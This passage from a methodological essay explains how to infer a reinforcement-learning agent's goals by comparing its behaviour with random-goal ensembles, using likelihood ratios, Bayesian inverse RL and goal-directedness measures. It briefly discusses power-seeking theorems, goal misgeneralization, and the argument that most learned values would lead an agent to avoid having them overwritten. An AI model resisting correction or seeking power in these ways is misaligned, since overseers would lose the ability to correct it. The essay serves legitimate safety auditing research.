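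- the order in which the agents learn, and what the early learners practise against
- the physical rules, such as whether one agent can block another

The opponents that the early learners train against are easy to overlook. In preliminary tests that they don't report in detail, Harris and Suo found that the human agent was easier to exploit after training against an AI agent with a fixed routine than after training against one that moved at random.

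### Training one agent for each goal

When optimal policies can't be computed exactly, the most direct substitute is to repeat the target's training with a different random reward each time. Every agent should have the same network design and amount of training as the target, and should be trained from scratch. Continuing from the target's network would take less computation, but the new agents could inherit the tendencies under investigation.

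The amount of training grows with the number of goals. Xu and Rivera's 100 Taxi agents needed a million episodes between them, even though Taxi is a toy environment. Using fewer agents makes the estimate less precise. With 50 agents and a true rate of 75%, the measured rate can easily be anywhere between 63% and 87%. The researcher can save effort by collecting one large set of moves and their results, then relabelling it with each new reward function, since the environment responds to an action in the same way whatever the agent's goal is.

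Some of these agents will fail to learn. If a goal rewards a single remote state, an agent may never reach it during training and will then act much as it did at the start. An ensemble with many such agents behaves more like the random-action baseline. Training several agents on the same goal, from different random starting points, shows how much of the variation comes from luck in training.

### One model for every reward

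A single network can also learn to act on many goals. A universal value function takes a goal, such as the coordinates of a place to reach, as an extra input and estimates how well an agent with that goal can do from each state. This suits goals that have an obvious description, unlike a random list of rewards.

Successor features separate where a policy leads from how much the agent likes it there. The researcher describes each state by a set of features and assumes that its reward is a weighted sum of them. For each policy, the model learns how much of each feature the agent will encounter, with later encounters discounted. The policy's value is the sum of these amounts multiplied by their weights, so evaluating it under a new goal only requires repeating the multiplication with new weights. On the fork at γ = 0.9, suppose the features record only which end state the agent is in. Going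 left produces 9 discounted visits to A, while going right and then to B2 produces 8.1 discounted visits to B2. With the rewards used above, these plans are worth 9 × 0.62 = 5.58 and 8.1 × 0.81 = 6.56.

Forward-backward representations learn the features as well. One network, B, gives each state a short vector. Another, F, gives a vector that summarises where the agent will go after taking action a in state s. Training adjusts both until their product, weighted by how common each state is in the training data, predicts the agent's future visits. Writing ρ(s′) for how common state s′ is, the value of an action is

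$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\underbrace{F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s')\,\rho(s')}_{\text{expected visits to }s'}\,r(s')=F(s,a,z)^{\top}z,\qquad z=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\rho}\big[B(s')\,r(s')\big]$$

The vector z represents the goal. To get an agent for a new reward function, the researcher computes z by averaging B(s′) times the reward over the data, and the agent then takes the action with the highest value in each state. According to *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this method can in theory represent any reward function, whereas ordinary successor features are limited to the features someone chose.

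In practice it falls short of that. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact representation needs vectors with at least as many entries as there are state-action pairs, which would be 3,000 for Taxi. With shorter vectors, the error in the estimated values can be arbitrarily large for some reward functions. Training may also fail to converge, because F depends on the agent's policy and the policy depends on F. The paper's simpler variant learns which states one fixed policy leads to and then improves on that policy once. It performed 24% better on average across ten control tasks, but improving a policy once doesn't generally make it optimal.

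*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) identifies another source of error in the usual method of choosing z, which makes the reconstructed rewards as accurate as possible on average. If only a few states have high rewards, this method fits the many low-reward states well and can misjudge the few that matter. The paper's method also pushes the reconstructed rewards of good and bad states apart. With forward-backward representations, it raised the rate at which a simulated four-legged robot reached its goal from 77.5% to 88.8% in a medium-sized maze and from 52.4% to 63.5% in a large one. The robots were still far from optimal, and on another data set for the large maze, their success rate fell from 51.5% to 45.7%.

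With functional reward encodings, one network compresses a sample of states and their rewards into a vector and learns to predict the rewards of other states from that vector. A policy network receives the vector and learns to earn high rewards across many randomly generated reward functions. The researcher can draw these functions from her own goal distribution, so the policy network trains on the kind of goal that the ensemble will contain.

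All these compressed models have trouble with the simplest goal distribution, an independent random reward for every state, because no short vector can summarise 500 unrelated numbers. With 50 features, the best reconstruction captures on average only about a tenth of the variation in such rewards. The rewards of some states also give an encoder no information about the rewards of the others. The models are better suited to goals with some structure, such as "be near the north wall". One alternative is to draw z at random and treat the reward function it implies as the goal, which Tu and colleagues describe as part of how such models train. This removes the reconstruction error, but the network's learned features then determine the goal distribution.

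The training data matter too. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that forward-backward methods rely on effective exploration, and *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a model trained on a fixed data set can make errors when judging actions outside it. If the data contain few trips to the left, every agent in the ensemble may misjudge the left branch in the same way, and adding more goals won't average the error out. The method in *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) reduces this risk by collecting data where the model is most uncertain. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the models adapt to new rewards within one environment but fail across environments, so a researcher who tests her target in twenty different mazes may need twenty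 models.

Two checks take little effort. Zheng and colleagues test whether a forward-backward model has converged by scaling up all the rewards or shifting them by the same amount. Neither change should affect the agent's choices if the environment never ends. The researcher can also build a smaller version of the environment, solve it exactly, and compare the baseline rates.

### Matching competence

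Differences in skill can look like differences in goals. Suppose each agent in the ensemble takes the worse branch for its goal 20% of the time. Out of 100 agents, 75 have goals that favour going right, and 60 of those do. Of the other 25, 5 go right by mistake. The baseline rate of going right falls from 75% to 65%, so a more skilled target that goes right looks more unusual than it should.

Repeated runs make this much worse. If the target goes right ten times out of ten, 75% of error-free agents would have done the same, but only 8% of agents that err independently on 20% of runs would have. The researcher might conclude that the target has a rare preference when it just makes fewer errors than the comparison agents.

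This confusion is especially likely with resource gathering, because resources help an agent only if it can use them later. A weak agent may ignore spare computing time because it can't plan what to do with it, even though the time would be useful for its goal. A capable target compared with an ensemble of such agents will seem to have a particular desire for computing time.

The usual measure of skill is normalised return, which is 0 for random actions and 1 for an optimal policy:

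$$\frac{V_R^{\pi}-V_R^{\text{random}}}{V_R^{*}-V_R^{\text{random}}}$$

With the rewards used above and no discounting, random actions earn 0.52 per step on average and the optimal policy earns 0.81. An agent that takes the wrong branch 20% of the time, but otherwise chooses well, averages 0.77 and so has a normalised return of 0.87. The researcher can keep only the ensemble members whose normalised return is close to the target's.

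The target's skill is hard to measure by its return, because the return depends on the target's goal, which is unknown. If a researcher scored Langosco and colleagues' agent on opening chests in mazes with surplus keys, its detours to collect those keys would lower its score, however efficiently it collected them. Measuring skill under the target's original training conditions is safer, because the intended goal and the likely alternatives lead to much the same behaviour there.

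Early stopping matches each agent's skill to the target's by saving copies during training and using the first copy to reach the target's normalised return. But a half-trained agent can make systematic mistakes. Like value iteration after five sweeps, it may have learned about nearby rewards but not distant ones, so it will undervalue moves that are rewarded late. If the target has finished training and errs for some other reason, agents matched this way still give the wrong baseline.

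A noisy-choice model starts from accurate action values and adds the mistakes afterwards:

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches the optimal policy. If the value of going left is 0.62 and the value of going right is 0.81, an agent with β = 10 goes right 87% of the time. If the values are 0.62 and 0.64, it goes right only 55% of the time. The agent therefore makes mistakes mostly where they lose little value, which seems more realistic than a fixed 20%. The researcher should first put all the reward functions on a common scale, because doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling β. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) points out that the standard forward-backward method may produce only deterministic policies, so with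 such a model she has to add the noise herself.

None of these methods reproduces the target's pattern of mistakes, so it makes sense to calculate the baseline rate at several skill levels around the target's. If the rate hardly changes, competence doesn't explain the result.

### Do trained agents behave like optimal ones?

Theorems about optimal policies would be of little use here if trained agents behaved quite differently. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the results to a range of decision-makers, from optimal to random, including some that learn by interacting with their environment. The extension relies on these decision-makers being retargetable, meaning that changing a parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect them from one set of outcomes to another.

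On the fork, the swapping argument also works for agents that choose the worse branch 20% of the time. For three quarters of the reward functions, these agents go right more often than left, although only 65% of their moves overall are to the right. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner adds that the more power is at stake, the larger the share of parameter settings that lead an agent to seek it.

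The condition has to hold for the whole training process, and poor exploration can weaken it. Suppose a learner tries A once and one randomly chosen B state once, then always returns to the better of the two. It goes right for only half of goals. The share rises to 2/3 if it tries two of the B states, and to 3/4 if it tries all three. A robot whose jammed wheel always pulls it right isn't retargetable. Retargetability can therefore support a prediction about which direction most trained agents will favor, but the researcher still has to measure the rate.

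Turner himself raised a different problem in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which argues that reward strengthens whatever led the agent to obtain it and doesn't necessarily become what the agent wants. If a robot earns a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training reinforces its tendency to notice and pick up rubbish, without necessarily making it care about the reward.

Turner contrasts this with value iteration, which passes the value of a highly rewarding state back to every state from which an agent can reach it. If taking a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, an agent following the resulting policy would travel there. A person who has never tried the drug has no such urge, and a real agent won't try everything either. Turner therefore thinks the theorems guaranteeing convergence to an optimal policy don't apply to realistic training. In a later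 note, he limits the essay to certain methods that adjust a policy directly and allows that the choice of algorithm might matter.

Training an agent on a random reward function may therefore not give it a random goal. The agent might instead learn an easier goal that correlated with the reward in training, as the agent in the key mazes apparently did. If the same easy goals are available whatever the reward, the ensemble could contain far fewer distinct goals than the researcher drew.

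A commenter on *Reward is not the optimization target* grants that learned policies probably aren't purely optimising anything, but points out that deep reinforcement learning typically searches for policies that achieve a lot of reward. An agent can therefore behave almost optimally in the situations it trained on without having any attitude to reward. The objection has more force when the researcher moves the ensemble to a new environment. Krakovna and Kramar partly allow for it in that case, since their training-compatible goals can differ from the training reward. Turner still accepts a form of convergence across goals, since he argues that most values an agent might acquire would lead it to avoid having those values overwritten.

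The objection doesn't affect agents whose policies the researcher calculates exactly, because their reward function is just the goal written down. It does mean that an exact ensemble gives the share of goals for which a behaviour is the best choice, while a trained ensemble gives the share of training rewards that produce it. If the target is a trained agent, both rates are relevant, and a large gap between them suggests that training in this environment creates habits that goals alone wouldn't explain.

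A researcher can also test whether a trained agent has the goal she tried to give it. Suppose she trains an agent on the fork with the rewards used above, and it learns to go right and then to B2. Before its next run, she shows it that B2 is closed. The best remaining end state is A, with a reward of 0.62, so an agent that pursues the sampled goal should now go left. If it still goes right, it may have learned only to turn right.

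## Calculating how strongly behaviour points to a particular goal

Once the researcher has the comparison agents, she can test a particular hypothesis about the target, such as "it wants B2". If b is the behaviour, G the suspected goal and D the goal distribution, the evidence for G is

$$\log_2 p(b\mid G)-\log_2\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\big[p(b\mid R)\big]$$

The strength of the evidence for goal G is the logarithm of the probability that an agent with that goal would show the behaviour, minus the logarithm of the baseline rate, which is the same probability averaged over random goals. This difference equals the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In base 2 it is measured in bits, so a ratio of 2 is one bit of evidence for G and a ratio of 4 is two bits. A ratio below 1 gives a negative number, which is evidence against G.

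The researcher has to average the probabilities before taking the logarithm. An agent that wants A never goes right, so the logarithm of its probability of going right is minus infinity. If she averaged the logarithms instead, this one goal would make the average minus infinity, however many other goals lead right.

### The fork in bits

Suppose the target goes right at the fork and then to B2. Without discounting or mistakes, the evidence that it wants B2 adds up as follows.

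| Step | Probability if it wants B2 | Share of random-goal agents | Likelihood ratio | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going right | 1 | 3/4 | 4/3 | 0.415 |
| Choosing B2 at the junction | 1 | 1/3 | 3 | 1.585 |
| Both | 1 | 1/4 | 4 | 2 |

The share in the second row is 1/3 because only agents that went right reach the junction, and a third of those have B2 as their favourite. Entering 1/4 there would count the first move twice.

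Going right supplies only about a fifth of the evidence, because it is the best move for most goals. If the target had gone left, that move alone would have given 2 bits of evidence for A.

A behaviour with baseline rate r can provide at most log₂(1/r) bits of evidence for any goal, since p(b | G) can't exceed 1. If 95% of the ensemble acquires spare computing time, seeing the target do the same provides at most 0.07 bits, even for the hypothesis that the target values computing time for its own sake. At a baseline rate of 1%, the limit is 6.6 bits.

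### Inferring goals with Bayes' theorem

The same calculation appears in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a probability distribution over reward functions, called the prior, and revise it after watching an agent act:

$$P(R\mid b)=\frac{p(b\mid R)\,P(R)}{p(b)}$$

In one example, an agent keeps returning to a state where its preferred action leads at random to one of three states. A high reward in any of the three would explain this behaviour, so the revised distribution has to assign some probability to each possibility.

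The denominator, p(b), is the probability of the behaviour averaged over the prior. If the researcher uses her goal distribution as the prior, p(b) equals the average in the formula for the evidence, and the likelihood ratio is the factor by which the observation multiplies a goal's probability. On the fork, the probability that B2 is the agent's favourite starts at 1/4, rises to 1/3 when the agent goes right, and reaches 1 when it enters B2. These are increases by factors of 4/3 and 3, as in the table.

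Ramachandran and Amir point out that this denominator is hard to compute. Their algorithm compares reward functions only with one another, so the denominator cancels. A researcher who wants a baseline can't cancel it, so she estimates it with the random-goal ensemble. Ramachandran and Amir did something similar to check their algorithm. In an environment with 16 states, they compared its output with the randomly generated reward functions that had produced the same behaviour, and the two matched closely.

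The goal distribution also limits how strongly behaviour can support a goal. If the distribution gives G a weight of 1/4, the average can't be less than a quarter of p(b | G), so the ratio can't exceed 4. A goal with a weight of 1/1,000 can have a ratio of up to 1,000, or about 10 bits, but it also needs more evidence to become probable. A ratio of 100 would raise its probability only from 0.1% to 10%.

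Psychologists have tested whether people infer goals this way. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a maze with three possible goals, A, B and C. They paused each animation and asked how likely each goal was. While the dot was on the shortest route to both A and B, people rated A and B about equally likely. They became confident only when it turned towards one of them. In some mazes, a gap in the wall gave a shortcut to B. If the dot went around the wall instead, people thought B less likely well before it turned.

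The dot took the same path with and without the gap, but that path was evidence against B only when there was a better route to B. Similarly, going right at the fork is evidence against A only because an agent that wants A would have a reason to go left.

*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applied the Bayesian method to language models. It treats a wide spread of probability over reward functions as a result to report, because many of them are then consistent with the behaviour. Some reward functions predict the same behaviour in every situation, so more observation cannot distinguish them.

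### Allowing for mistakes

Agents make mistakes, so p(b | G) has to include a model of error. Without one, a single wrong move would rule out a goal. Ramachandran and Amir use the noisy-choice model, in which one number represents how reliably the agent chooses well.

That number can greatly change the result. Suppose the target goes left, which counts against B2. If all agents take the wrong branch 1% of the time, the move has probability 0.01 for an agent that wants B2 and 0.255 for an agent with a random goal, so the evidence for B2 is −4.7 bits. If they take it 20% of the time, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.35, and the evidence is −0.8 bits.

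An agent's error rate may also depend on its distance from the goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the share of optimal moves fell steadily as that distance increased, up to about 20 steps. For such an agent, a wrong turn far from a suspected goal is weaker evidence against that goal than a wrong turn nearby, but a model with a constant error rate gives both the same weight.

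A change of goal can also look like a mistake. Baker and colleagues compared several models with people's judgements. In the simplest model, the agent has a single fixed goal, so a detour can only be erratic behaviour. This model's predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with people's ratings, compared with 0.97 for a model in which the goal occasionally changes. When people watched a whole path and then judged what the agent had wanted at an earlier point, the correlations were 0.57 and 0.95.

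### Comparing a count with the ensemble

Often the behaviour is a quantity, such as how many resources the agent holds at the end, and the researcher has no precise hypothesis about the goal. She can then ask how unusual the target would be as a member of the ensemble. If k of the N random-goal agents hold at least as much as the target, then

$$p=\frac{k+1}{N+1}$$

Suppose the target finishes with 40 units of computing time, and 149 of 999 random-goal agents finish with 40 or more. Then p = 150/1,000 = 0.15. About one random-goal agent in seven would finish with at least that much, so the target's total isn't unusual.

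The added ones account for the target itself. If its goal is another random draw, the target is one of 1,000 agents of the same kind and is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the probability that it is among the top 150 is 150/1,000. Ties count as "at least as much", which can only make the test more cautious.

*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that using k/N instead, as much published genetics research did, gives too many false alarms. With 20 simulations and a threshold of 5%, the test gives a false alarm 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time. It can also give p = 0, even though a finite number of simulations can't show that something never happens. With (k+1)/(N+1) and 999 agents, the smallest possible p is 0.001.

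A low p means that the target is unusual compared with random-goal agents, but it isn't necessarily evidence for a particular goal. Suppose the researcher also builds agents that value computing time for its own sake, and these typically finish with about 200 units. If 0.5% of these agents and 2% of random-goal agents finish with exactly 40 units, the likelihood ratio is 1/4. Holding 40 units is then evidence against the suspected goal, even though 40 is more than most random-goal agents hold. The researcher needs the second group of agents to find out whether the target is unusual in the way her hypothesis predicts.

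The ratio also inherits the sampling error of the baseline rate. For a rate r estimated from N goals, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{N}}$$

With a rate of 0.75 and 1,000 goals, the standard error is 0.014. The true rate is probably within 0.027 of the estimate, so the evidence from going right is between about 0.36 and 0.47 bits, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

Rare behaviours require more goals, because the accuracy of the likelihood ratio depends on the relative error in the estimated rate. If the true rate is 1%, the standard error with 1,000 goals is only 0.3 percentage points, but a ratio that should be 100 could come out between about 60 and 270. If none of the 1,000 agents shows the behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The researcher can then claim a ratio of around 330 for a goal that guarantees the behaviour, but not an infinite one.

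### Why ten runs can be worth no more than one

Suppose the target goes right at the fork in ten identical runs. If agents make no mistakes, three quarters of the ensemble also go right in all ten runs, because their goals are fixed. The likelihood ratio is therefore still 4/3, or 0.415 bits. Raising the baseline rate to the tenth power gives 0.75¹⁰ = 0.056 and a ratio of 17.8, or 4.2 bits, but this wrongly treats the runs as independent.

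The mistake is to average over goals separately for each run:

$$\mathbb{E}_R\left[\prod_i p(b_i\mid R)\right]\neq\prod_i\mathbb{E}_R\left[p(b_i\mid R)\right]$$

Ramachandran and Amir multiply the probabilities of an agent's successive actions for one reward function at a time. Once the goal is known, an earlier action doesn't help predict a later one in a given state. But while the goal is unknown, the first run gives evidence about it, which changes what to expect in the second. The researcher should therefore multiply the probabilities of the runs for each goal, then average the results over goals.

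If agents make mistakes, repeated runs do help, up to a point. Suppose every agent takes the wrong branch 20% of the time. A move to the right in a single run then gives a ratio of 1.23 for B2, because the move might have been a mistake. If the agent moves right in two runs out of two, the ratio is 1.31, and after ten out of ten it is 1.33. More runs make a mistake a less likely explanation, but the ratio can never exceed 4/3, because agents with goals that favour B1 or B3 would move right just as often.

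To learn more, the researcher has to change the situation between runs. She could shuffle the four end states among their positions before each run and let the agent see where each one is. Whichever end state an agent prefers, it now has a three-quarters chance of being on the right in each run, independently of the other runs. A random-goal agent therefore goes right ten times in a row with probability 0.056.

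A target that goes right every time despite the shuffling is probably not choosing by end state. It may like the junction itself, prefer the right-hand side, or have a jammed wheel. The runs favour each of these explanations over a random goal by a factor of 17.8, and the factor keeps growing with further runs. The limit on the ratio doesn't apply because a distribution over end-state rewards gives no weight to a preference for the junction itself.

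The limit does apply to B2. Even if the target follows B2 to its new position in every run, the ratio stays at 4, because a quarter of the ensemble would do the same. But the shuffled runs make it much less likely that the target was going to B2 out of habit.

### The cost of testing many behaviours

A researcher who tests twenty behaviours at the 5% level will often get at least one significant result, even for an agent with a random goal. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each behaviour needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less. Holm's version is slightly more lenient. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

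Stricter thresholds require larger ensembles. With 99 agents, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, so even the most extreme behaviour could not pass a threshold of 0.0025, which requires at least 399 agents.

Small errors in p become serious when there are many tests. Phipson and Smyth describe a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 simulations for each. If the study calculates p as k/N, about 30 genes will have p = 0 by chance, and no correction can remove them, since zero is below every threshold. A program that scans an AI agent's logs for thousands of possible habits would have the same problem.

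Likelihood ratios also need correcting if the researcher picks the goal after watching the agent. Whichever end state an error-free agent reaches on the fork, the goal of reaching that state gains 2 bits. The researcher would have picked whichever of the four candidate goals fitted, so she should subtract log₂ 4 = 2 bits, which leaves 0 bits of evidence. If she had named B2 beforehand, she could count the full 2 bits.

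### Random actions as the null: maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It also subtracts one logarithm from another, but the second comes from random actions:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t\left(\log\pi_{\beta}(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{\text{number of actions}}\right)\right]$$

Here π is the target's policy, U is the suspected goal, and $\pi_\beta$ is a noisy agent that pursues U with skill β. The measure uses whichever β best predicts the target's behaviour. Since β can be negative, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as highly as one that always runs towards it.

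The fork example shows how much the choice of null hypothesis matters. The ratios below compare each hypothesis first with random actions and then with random goals.

| What the target does | Hypothesis | Ratio against random actions | Ratio against random goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes right, then to B2 | It wants B2 | 6 | 4 |
| Goes right, then to B2 | It wants any of the three B states | 2 | 4/3 |
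| Goes left | It wants A | 2 | 4 |

B2 gains more than A when the baseline is random actions, because reaching B2 takes two correct choices instead of one. They gain the same amount with random goals as the baseline, because each is the favourite outcome of a quarter of the agents in the ensemble. The 6 in the first row is 4 × 1.5, where 1.5 is the policy's coherence ratio.

The second row gives less evidence than the first under either null. Reaching any B state is an easy goal, which random actions achieve half the time. MacDermott and colleagues found a similar effect in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where the agent must cross from one top corner to the other. A cliff runs along the top row, and wind sometimes blows the agent a square closer to it. The researchers enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and calculated the MEG of an optimal policy each time.

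| Squares in the goal region | MEG for the actual goal | MEG for the best-fitting goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual goal falls by about half overall, although it rises slightly between three squares and four. MacDermott and colleagues explain that when more policies do well at a goal, an agent's success is weaker evidence that it was pursuing that goal.

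The scores in the last column come from using a neural network to search for the reward function that best predicted the policy. They stay high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so it looks like an agent that wants only those. An observer who relied on the best-fitting goal would think the agent is pickier than it is. Similarly, an agent that would accept any B state but happens to choose B2 looks as if it wants B2 in particular.

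In a second experiment, the agent chose at random in a growing share of its moves. When a tenth of its moves were random, the environment's own reward scored only 2.4, while the best-fitting reward function scored 26.1. The first score was probably low because mistakes that lose a lot of reward are rare in the noisy-agent model, but this agent was as likely to blunder beside the cliff as anywhere else. A researcher who uses the wrong model of error can miss a goal that the agent pursues in nine-tenths of its moves.

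Searching for the best-fitting goal is also risky if the list of candidates is long enough. MacDermott and colleagues note that any policy without randomness gets the highest possible score if the candidates include goals about the agent's own actions, since one of those goals will reward exactly what the agent did. Averaging over goals avoids this because the many other goals pull the average down.

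### Reflexes as the null: *Agents and Devices*

Orseau and colleagues average over goals, but they compare the average with reflexes, which they call "devices", instead of random actions. Each device is a table of rules that lists a move for each of 24 possible situations, and there are about 280 trillion such tables. They average over the possible rules and error rates, then do the same for agents whose goal is to reach one of four balloons. Before observing a path, they treat devices and agents as equally likely.

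| Path of the triangle | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | over 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Heads for magenta, then turns to green | Agent, if goals can change | 700 trillion to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

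Running in circles serves none of the four goals, but it is so regular that it could have seemed purposeful if compared only with random actions. In one test the triangle also followed walls, which the rule "turn right at a wall" explained far better than a desire to avoid them.

The wasteful trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct trip to the magenta one. Orseau and colleagues say this is because the blue balloon is hard to reach. Their explanation fits the CliffWorld result that harder goals give more evidence.

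The result for the fourth path depends heavily on what the researchers assumed about goals. If an agent has to keep the same goal throughout, devices are the better explanation by about a trillion to one. Allowing occasional changes of goal reverses this. The triangle entered a corridor leading away from the magenta balloon, which made magenta an unlikely target but didn't distinguish between the other three, much as going right at the fork rules out A and leaves B1, B2 and B3.

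The odds in the table are for having some goal, not a particular one. Since each balloon has a weight of 1/4, going straight to the magenta balloon can give at most 2 bits of evidence that the agent wants that balloon rather than one chosen at random. The same path gives about 10 bits of evidence that the agent wants some balloon rather than being a device. A researcher could correctly report all 12 bits as evidence for magenta only if a device were the sole alternative.

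Rajcic and Søgaard argue that scores like these indicate only how well a formal model fits a system. For example, the method gave odds of 12 to 1 for devices on the random path, even though the triangle was following no rules and neither explanation was good. A third hypothesis, that the triangle picks each of its four moves with equal probability, would have beaten devices by about 20 to 1 if it had been included.

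## Telling a wanted means from a useful one

An agent that values options or resources for their own sake is hard to detect with a random-goal baseline, because most other agents also gather resources and keep their options open. It differs from them in how much it will give up to do this, so a researcher can learn more by requiring a larger sacrifice for the same behaviour.

### Putting a price on the junction

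The researcher could add a second group of agents to the fork, drawing their end-state rewards from [0,1] as usual but adding a bonus of 0.5 for reaching the junction. These agents like having a choice, whichever end state they then choose. There is no discounting. A single bonus would not affect an average over an endless future, so each agent receives its end-state reward once and adds the bonus to it.

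An agent in this group goes left only if A is worth over 0.5 more than the best B state. For a bonus b and a reward a for A, all three B rewards fall below a − b with probability (a − b)³, so

$$P(\text{right})=1-\int_b^1(a-b)^3\,da=1-\frac{(1-b)^4}{4}$$

With b = 0.5, 98.4% of these agents go right, compared with 75% of the random-goal ensemble. The likelihood ratio is 1.31 (0.39 bits), close to the limit of 4/3 for a free move to the right.

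Now suppose going right costs every agent 0.5. In the second group the price cancels the bonus, so 75% go right. In the ensemble, an agent goes right only if its best B reward m beats A by more than the price c, which has probability m − c. The best of three uniform draws has density 3m², so

$$P(\text{right})=\int_c^1(m-c)\,3m^2\,dm=(1-c)-\frac{1-c^4}{4}$$

At c = 0.5, this is 26.6%, and the likelihood ratio rises to 2.82, or 1.5 bits. If the price is lower than the bonus, the first formula applies to the second group, with b equal to the difference. If the price is higher, the second formula applies, with c equal to the difference.

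| Price of going right | Random-goal agents that go right | Agents with the bonus that go right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 98.4% | 1.31 |
| 0.25 | 50.1% | 92.1% | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 26.6% | 75% | 2.82 |
| 0.75 | 7.9% | 50.1% | 6.33 |
| 0.9 | 1.4% | 35.6% | 25.4 |

The penalty for going right helps because the bonus then changes the first move for more goals. Without the penalty, most agents would go right anyway, so the bonus changes the first move for only 23% of goals. With a penalty of 0.5, it changes the move for 48%.

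A match with the baseline therefore doesn't show that the preference is absent. If a researcher initially sees a 10% chance that the target has the bonus, a move to the right raises this to 13% if the move carries no penalty, and to 24% if it carries a penalty of 0.5. A move to the left with no penalty is much more informative. Only 1.6% of agents with the bonus make it, compared with 25% of the ensemble, so it lowers the odds that the target has the bonus by a factor of 16.

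The penalty for going right must be the same for the ensemble as for the target. With a penalty of 0.5, agents with the bonus go right 75% of the time, the same as the baseline rate with no penalty. A researcher who forgot to apply the penalty to the ensemble would therefore see no difference between the two and miss the preference.

The result also depends on how much the agent values the end states. An agent that doesn't value the junction itself but values B2 at 2, well above the range in the ensemble, will always go right despite a penalty of 0.5. The likelihood ratio for this hypothesis is 3.76, so going right despite the penalty supports it even more than it supports the bonus hypothesis. The researcher can tell the two hypotheses apart by closing B2. With the same penalty, 67% of agents with the bonus still go right, compared with only 21% of agents that wanted B2.

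### Taking away the use

A researcher can also keep the means available but remove its use, as Langosco and colleagues did by supplying more keys than chests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar case, where agents gather apples and can pick up shields against monsters. A collision destroys both the monster and the shield, so shields are useless once no monsters are left. An agent trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than one trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include situations without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agent. The 200-step agent is a useful comparison because it had the same task and had learned when to stop collecting shields.

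Options are harder than keys or shields to separate from their use. Closing the exits from the junction would make it useless, but it would also remove the options that the agent is supposed to like. One solution is to find out which end state the agent likes best, then put that state behind the left door as well. The junction still offers three outcomes, but no agent needs it to reach its favourite. If going right carries even a small penalty, every error-free agent in the ensemble goes left, while an agent with a bonus of 0.5 goes right whenever the penalty is below 0.5.

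This test works only if the agent is sure of its preferences and trusts the left door to work. An agent that expects to change its mind, or thinks the door may jam, has an ordinary reason to give something up for the junction.

### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Even perfect knowledge of what an agent does in one environment is usually not enough to determine its reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), call this problem degeneracy, meaning that many reward functions make the same policy optimal. For example, if an agent on the fork has its two highest rewards at B2 (0.81) and A (0.62), it goes to B2. It would do the same with any bonus at the junction, or with a penalty there of up to 0.19.

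Some changes to a reward function make no difference in any environment. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied shaping, the practice of adding rewards to speed up learning. They assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the change in potential to the reward for each move:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

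Suppose the junction has a potential of 0.5 and every other state has zero. Without discounting, the agent gains 0.5 when it enters the junction and loses 0.5 when it leaves. These cancel, so the agent goes right exactly as often as before. The earlier bonus changed behaviour because the agent kept it. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, apart from rescaling, differences in potential are the only additions guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy if nothing is known about the environment.

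An agent's initial expectations can have the same effect as shaping. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner given shaping rewards makes the same updates throughout training as one that starts with correspondingly higher estimates of its actions' value. For a broad class of policies, the two also behave indistinguishably. An agent's early tendency to head for the junction could therefore come from extra reward or from high initial estimates.

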